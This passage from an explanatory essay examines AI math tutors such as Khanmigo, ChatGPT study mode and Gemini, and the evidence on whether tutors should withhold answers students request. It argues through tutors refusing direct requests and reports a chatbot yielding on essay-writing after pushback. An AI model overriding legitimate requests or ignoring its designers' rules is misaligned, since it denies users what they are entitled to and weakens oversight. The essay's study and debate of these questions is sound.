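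Khanmigo's suggested prompts allow a partial test of DiCerbo's explanation. A student who couldn't put a question into words could click "Help me check my answer", and Oreopoulos and Low counted clicks as messages. Yet in five out of six sessions with a mistake, the student neither typed nor clicked anything, so trouble wording a question cannot be the main reason for the low use. Mishra's argument is harder to test this way, because a student who doesn't see that there is anything to discuss and one who doesn't care would produce the same counts.

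Oreopoulos and Low emphasize motivation most. Discussing a mistake takes immediate effort, while the benefit is distant and uncertain. One student, in their paraphrase, told Khanmigo "just give me it" because the student saw no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong. Khan told Chalkbeat that the findings had highlighted "how much motivation matters". In *Why Sal Khan't*, Mishra attributes the lack of motivation to the work itself. He argues that Khan learns a subject to make a video about it, but the students had nothing to make and so had no reason to push through the difficult parts.

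Even if their motivation was low, these students practiced mathematics on Khan Academy for an average of about half an hour a week, roughly the amount its makers recommend. They did the exercises the session required but mostly skipped the optional conversation with the tutor.

Dan Meyer, a former mathematics teacher who writes about education technology, finds it odd to call children bad at asking questions. In *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, he says it is more likely that chatbots are bad at inviting, understanding and answering those questions. He also thinks a chatbot lacks the relationship that a human tutor can draw on. In an earlier post, *It's Pretty Clear That These Math Students Aren't Interested in Learning From an AI Chatbot Tutor*, he argued that most students in a mathematics class want to talk to the people around them and to seem clever to them. A full-time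 tutor who responded to the Khanmigo post estimated that only 20% of the job was teaching mathematics, and said the rest was building confidence and remembering to ask about things like the novel a student was writing.

Some evidence suggests that people affect how much students use an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study of a reading program in American elementary schools, where encouragement from human tutors got students to use the program more but did not raise their achievement. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial of Goblins, a mathematics program with an AI tutor, among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, and half of them solved at least two problems a week. Jing Liu, who led the research, suspects that the talking avatar made students want to use the program.

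Goblins is weak support for Meyer, though. Teachers chose and assigned the problems, which could explain the higher use as well as the avatar could. Only 6% of the students used the program for half an hour a week. Solving two problems a week also requires much less of students than discussing their mistakes, and the Tennessee students would probably have done it easily.

The Tennessee data cannot show whether Meyer or Oreopoulos and Low are closer to the truth, because students may leave the chat empty either when they would rather talk to a person or when they would rather not talk about mathematics at all. To separate these two reasons, researchers could offer some students a human tutor through the same chat window and compare how often they and the students offered the AI tutor asked for help after a mistake.

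In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan writes that the first version did not change learning as much as many had hoped, but he does not accept that AI tutoring has failed. He says that for students who engaged, it probed their reasoning, challenged faulty logic and behaved like a human tutor. He gives no figures for this. He cites gains among students in Newark, New Jersey, who used Khan Academy, but does not separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises. The Tennessee trial does not contradict him, because most students there had too few conversations of this kind to show whether they worked.

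## Who should decide when a student gets the answer

A student who types "just give me the equation" has made a clear request. A tutor that replies with another question overrides it, and whoever designed or assigned the tutor owes the student a justification. The usual one rests on four premises:

1. The student wants to learn the material.
2. The request for the answer serves a shorter-term wish, such as finishing tonight's homework, that conflicts with learning it.
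3. The tutor can distinguish such a request from one that would help the student learn.
4. A student who is refused will go back to the problem, and will not just get the answer from another chatbot.

If all four conditions hold, refusing to give the answer serves the student's own aim, much as a friend might hide the cigarettes of someone who has asked for help quitting. If the student doesn't want to learn the material, the tutor is imposing somebody else's aim. Schools do that to children every day, often with good reason, but it needs a different justification. It is harder to justify for college students, whom OpenAI had in mind when it designed study mode.

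### What students say they want

*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 students in grades 7 to 11 at three public schools in China. When stuck on a mathematics problem, 65.6% wanted hints so that they could keep thinking, 17.5% wanted more time, and 13.9% wanted the tutor to ask what they did not understand. Only 3.0%, or ten students, wanted the correct answer straight away. Asked in an open question what an AI tutor should never do, 54.9% wrote that it should never give the answer directly.

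These replies support the premise that students want to learn, and the 54.9% come close to permitting a tutor to refuse them. But the open question invited students to name something to forbid. Teachers had passed on the invitations, and even in an anonymous survey students know which reply makes them sound like good students. Hardly any grade 12 students took part, because of exams, so the survey largely missed those with the strongest reasons to want a quick answer. The replies also favour hints over questions by nearly five to one, which is a problem for tutors that mainly ask questions.

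Students' behaviour looks different from their survey answers. The Tennessee students mostly did not use Khanmigo, and university students in the chat-log studies often worked round a tutor's guidance. This fits the second premise, which predicts that students will sincerely prefer hints when they fill in a survey and then want the answer when homework is due. However, these are different students in different countries, and Li and colleagues did not observe their own respondents at work. Also, not every request for an answer comes from a conflict between two wishes. The Tennessee student who saw no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong may not have wanted to learn from it, in which case the tutor had no such wish to protect.

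Students who prefer hints can also want the answer in the end. If a tutor could detect that they were stuck, 52.4% of the Chinese students would want small hints first and then gradually stronger help, while 24.2% would want help only when they asked.

### Telling one request from another

Suppose two students working on the dog yard problem both type "what's the equation?", one after a minute and the other after an evening and two pages of failed attempts. A general chatbot receives the same words from both. A third student has already written 2x + 2y - 10 = 500 and wants to know whether it is right. Refusing to tell this student doesn't protect any learning, since the student has already done the work.

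The student who is checking an answer is the easiest to accommodate. The tutor can ask what they have so far and confirm it if it is correct, which takes the student one line of typing. The student who has been stuck all evening is harder to accommodate, because they may have only wrong equations to show, or may be too tired to type them out. Knowing how long a student had been stuck would help, and 55.2% of the Chinese students were willing to share that. But to tell an hour of work from an hour with the page open during dinner, the tutor would also need to know whether the student was paying attention, and only 34.8% would share that.

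OpenAI nevertheless acts on such judgements when ChatGPT for Teens redirects students to study mode. *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a Business Insider test at launch in which the teen version refused to write an essay but gave in after slight pushback. A stricter filter would stop more of these requests, but it would also turn away more students with good reasons for asking. James Donovan, who leads OpenAI's research on learning, acknowledged a similar problem in Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT 'study mode' feature aims to encourage critical thinking* (2025). He said OpenAI was working on ways to detect cheating but could not rely on them yet because "the false positive rate is too high".

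A tutor that gives stronger help step by step, and the answer last, has less need to guess whether a student is stuck or only wants to copy. A student who has been stuck all evening gets the answer after a few exchanges. The drawback is that a student who only wants to copy can also get it by sitting through the hints.

The premise that students go back to work when a tutor refuses them the answer is the least well tested, and the Tennessee trial does not help test it. Students are more likely to go back to work in a supervised lesson, where a teacher can see the screen.

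### The off switch

OpenAI left the decision with the student when it launched study mode. Leah Belsky, who runs its education business, told reporters that "learning requires friction", but students could turn study mode off at any time. In Langreo (2025), *What Teachers Should Know About ChatGPT's New Study Mode Feature*, Abhi Muchhal of OpenAI's product team said the company wanted study mode to be "learner-led" and to work out what each learner was "optimizing for". Muchhal was describing how the tutor adapts its questions, but the same reasoning supports letting students turn it off, because a learner-led product has little reason to refuse answers to a student whose goal is finished homework.

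Donovan told Times Higher Education that study mode "forces cognitive engagement", but it can do so only while it is on. He said students would choose to keep using it because once they noticed that they remembered more and learned faster, a "feedback loop" would keep them in the mode. OpenAI could check this by counting how many students who try study mode are still using it a month later. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT*, however, concluded that using it would take "a committed student".

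Nick Phillips, a mathematics teacher in Pennsylvania, told Langreo that the new mode was "awesome" because it could give students scaffolding when no teacher was there. He encourages his own students to use AI to check their work or get unstuck on a complicated problem. A mode that students couldn't turn off would handle those two uses worst. His main worry was that the AI would get things wrong. Glenn Kleiman, a senior adviser at Stanford's graduate school of education, thought the feature was generally good but asked whether a tool designed for college students would suit younger ones.

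Racquel Gibson, a high-school mathematics teacher in Miami, supports more intervention. In OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT for Teens, she praised reminders that guide students step by step and do "not simply hand them an answer". OpenAI chose that quotation for its publicity, and the reminders Gibson endorsed redirect students without blocking them from getting the answer.

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, called the optional study mode "a PR exercise masquerading as pedagogical safeguard" in *Another death in the AI-in-education family* (2026). That spring OpenAI had dropped study mode from ChatGPT's visible menu, and web users could reach it only by typing a slash. Donovan told Riley in a debate that ChatGPT would instead detect when students were trying to study and hold back answers by itself. Blockchain.News' *ChatGPT Study Mode removal sparks learning risks* (2026)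 reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, also objected to the quiet removal, arguing that default answers harm learning compared with tutoring.

Study mode has since returned to ChatGPT's menus, but the episode showed a weakness in calling the product learner-led. Students can choose a questioning tutor only if they can find it, and OpenAI controls the menu. Mollick's objection is also about the default, which is what students get if they don't choose a mode. OpenAI could make questioning the default for schoolwork and let students turn it off. Students would still decide, but the ones who want direct answers, rather than the ones who want questions, would have to change the setting.

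The study hours in ChatGPT for Teens do something close to this. A teenager can set them on Sunday for the weekday evenings ahead. This arrangement fits the argument for overriding a request better than any other, because the student who wants the answer is the one who set the schedule. That advantage disappears when a parent sets the hours. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the teenager can't change a parent's settings but can unlink the two accounts at any time, which notifies the parent. The hours also don't apply to conversations the teenager has already started.

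### What Khan Academy decides for students

On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy began opening Khanmigo automatically for students, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it or in how many messages they sent once they had started.

The redesign that reached district partners in summer 2026 goes further and activates Khanmigo throughout practice. It came after the Tennessee trial ended, so the trial's results do not apply to it. Students now also earn gems for their work and can spend them on accessories for Khanmigo. Khan Academy says that students who get stuck on an exercise can use hints and worked examples, so they can see how a solution goes without having to persuade the tutor.

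Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy ran about 20 product tests covering more than 15 million tutoring conversations. Each test compared a modified version of Khanmigo with the existing one. The main measure of learning was next-item correctness, meaning whether a student solves the next problem on the same skill, in the same session, without Khanmigo's help. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers improved this by 3.4%. Pointing out earlier skills the student had not mastered and offering a short review improved it by 2.7%.

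Khan Academy announces a "six-percentage-point improvement", apparently by adding the two figures to get 6.1. The addition is doubtful because the gains come from separate tests and may overlap, since both changes give Khanmigo information about what a student is struggling with. Khan Academy does not report a test comparing both changes together with neither change. It also gives the separate gains in per cent, which may mean relative gains rather than percentage points. If half the students had been getting the next problem right, a 3.4% relative gain would raise that to 51.7%, and the two gains together would add about 3 percentage points, not 6.

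Khan Academy describes next-item correctness as a "direct measure of independent learning transfer". That overstates what it measures, because the next item tests the same skill a few minutes later. In the fence experiment, the benefit of questioning did not carry over to less familiar problems. Oreopoulos and Low also mention a companion experiment with a single class in the Tennessee district. It randomised access to an AI tutor and whether students had to use it after mistakes. AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but the effects on a short test a week later were small and imprecisely estimated.

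One of the product tests is more directly relevant to withholding answers. Khanmigo uses a second AI system, hidden from the student, to check the mathematics. Khan Academy told this system to check only the steps the student had already taken and to stop working out the rest of the solution. Khanmigo then gave away the answer half as often, presumably because it less often had the answer available. Khan Academy treated this as a success because it counts giving the answer before a student's attempt as a harm. It says its quality measures "held steady" in this group of tests, but reports no gain in next-item correctness from the drop in giveaways. If giveaways were already rare, halving them could have had little effect on the average. Still, a company with this many conversations could find out whether earlier answers help or hurt by randomising when Khanmigo gives them.

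### What a school can lock

When OpenAI launched study mode, Belsky said the company was not offering tools for parents or administrators to lock students into it, though it might explore them. As of late 2026, administrators can lock students into study mode only in what OpenAI calls "some eligible" workspaces on ChatGPT Edu, its product for educational institutions.

The lock does not cover GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, or Projects, which keep related chats and files together. A student can also ask the same question from a personal account.

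OpenAI uses gentler measures for under-18s on personal accounts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* says only that homework reminders "may suggest" study mode. OpenAI's firmest lock is in ChatGPT Edu, which is mostly for higher education, so the lock mainly affects adults, for whom the case for overriding a request is weakest.

Schools can also set aside time for a tutor, though in Tennessee that produced much more practice than conversation.

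### When teachers design the tutor

A teacher can set more specific rules than an administrator, for example by withholding solutions to this week's homework but explaining last week's. The largest test of leaving such decisions to teachers is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, published in November 2026. It involved about 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics, optimisation and data analysis. Instructors proposed AI tools for their own courses. The researchers then randomly chose which classes would start using them immediately and which would wait a term, and compared each class's exam results with those of its earlier students.

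On supervised exams without AI, scores rose by 0.32 SD in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 SD in the analysis of whole classes. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half an SD. The researchers dropped ten class-terms (a class in one term) because students could have used AI in the exams. They had not planned this exclusion, but keeping those classes would have mixed what students had learned with what they could do with AI's help.

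The trial found no detectable change in measures of engagement such as attendance, homework completion and time on the course website. The estimates were slightly below zero, but a modest effect in either direction is possible. These measures don't show how much students used the AI tools, and one instructor said that "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once".

The trial cannot show whether questioning students raised their scores, although most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they received an answer. The researchers randomised whether a class got its instructor's tools, not whether those tools asked questions or gave answers. The instructors devised 33 types of use, and the average class combined three teaching functions. Coaches that used Socratic questioning appeared in 19 classes, tutors for practice and exam preparation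 in 18, and tools for finding course materials and handling logistics in 25. Any of these could have raised scores, and the researchers say that the trial was too small to separate their effects.

Students' comments also leave open who should decide when a student gets the answer. Among students who described what they valued, 49.2% mentioned practice and exam preparation, while only 2.0% mentioned support for critical thinking, one of whom liked getting hints before answers. Among those who suggested improvements, 19.9% wanted clearer or deeper explanations. Some instructors also could not fully control the tutors they had designed. One changed the instructions several times, "but it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions".

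Teachers had an even larger role in a trial in Sierra Leone that Google ran with the organisation Fab AI. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary classrooms. The researchers randomly assigned half the classrooms to use Guided Learning, the questioning mode of the Gemini chatbot, in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a class discussion and summed up. The other classrooms had their usual lessons, although their teachers had the same training.

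Students in the Guided Learning classrooms gained 0.258 SD more, with a margin of error from 0.027 to 0.488. About 69% of them reached the 12-hour target. Unlike in Tennessee, talking to the tutor was the exercise itself, and students shared a screen with a partner and then joined a class discussion. This probably explains much of the difference in use. Gemini asked scaffolding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%, but no classroom had the same lessons with a tutor that gave answers. Google describes the programme as an "integrated approach" rather than a technological fix.

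In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind reports that questions seeking a solution fell from 25% in the first week to 10% in the last, and takes this as proof that students "didn't just want answers". The fall could mean that students grew used to being questioned, but teachers wrote the opening prompts and may have become better at it. In the technical report, students focused on getting direct answers in only 5.0% of conversations over the whole trial, which is lower than the figure for either week, so the two documents probably count different things.

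Students who were already stronger in mathematics gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each SD of prior skill, so a student one SD above the average would have gained about 0.45 SD and a student one SD below it about 0.06 SD. That pattern fits Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's argument about beginners. Google suspects other barriers, including motivation, reading and unfamiliarity with computers. Students who struggle to read would also have trouble with an explanation from Gemini. In later trials, Google plans to link tutoring moves to learning outcomes, which could show whether the weaker students needed the answer sooner.
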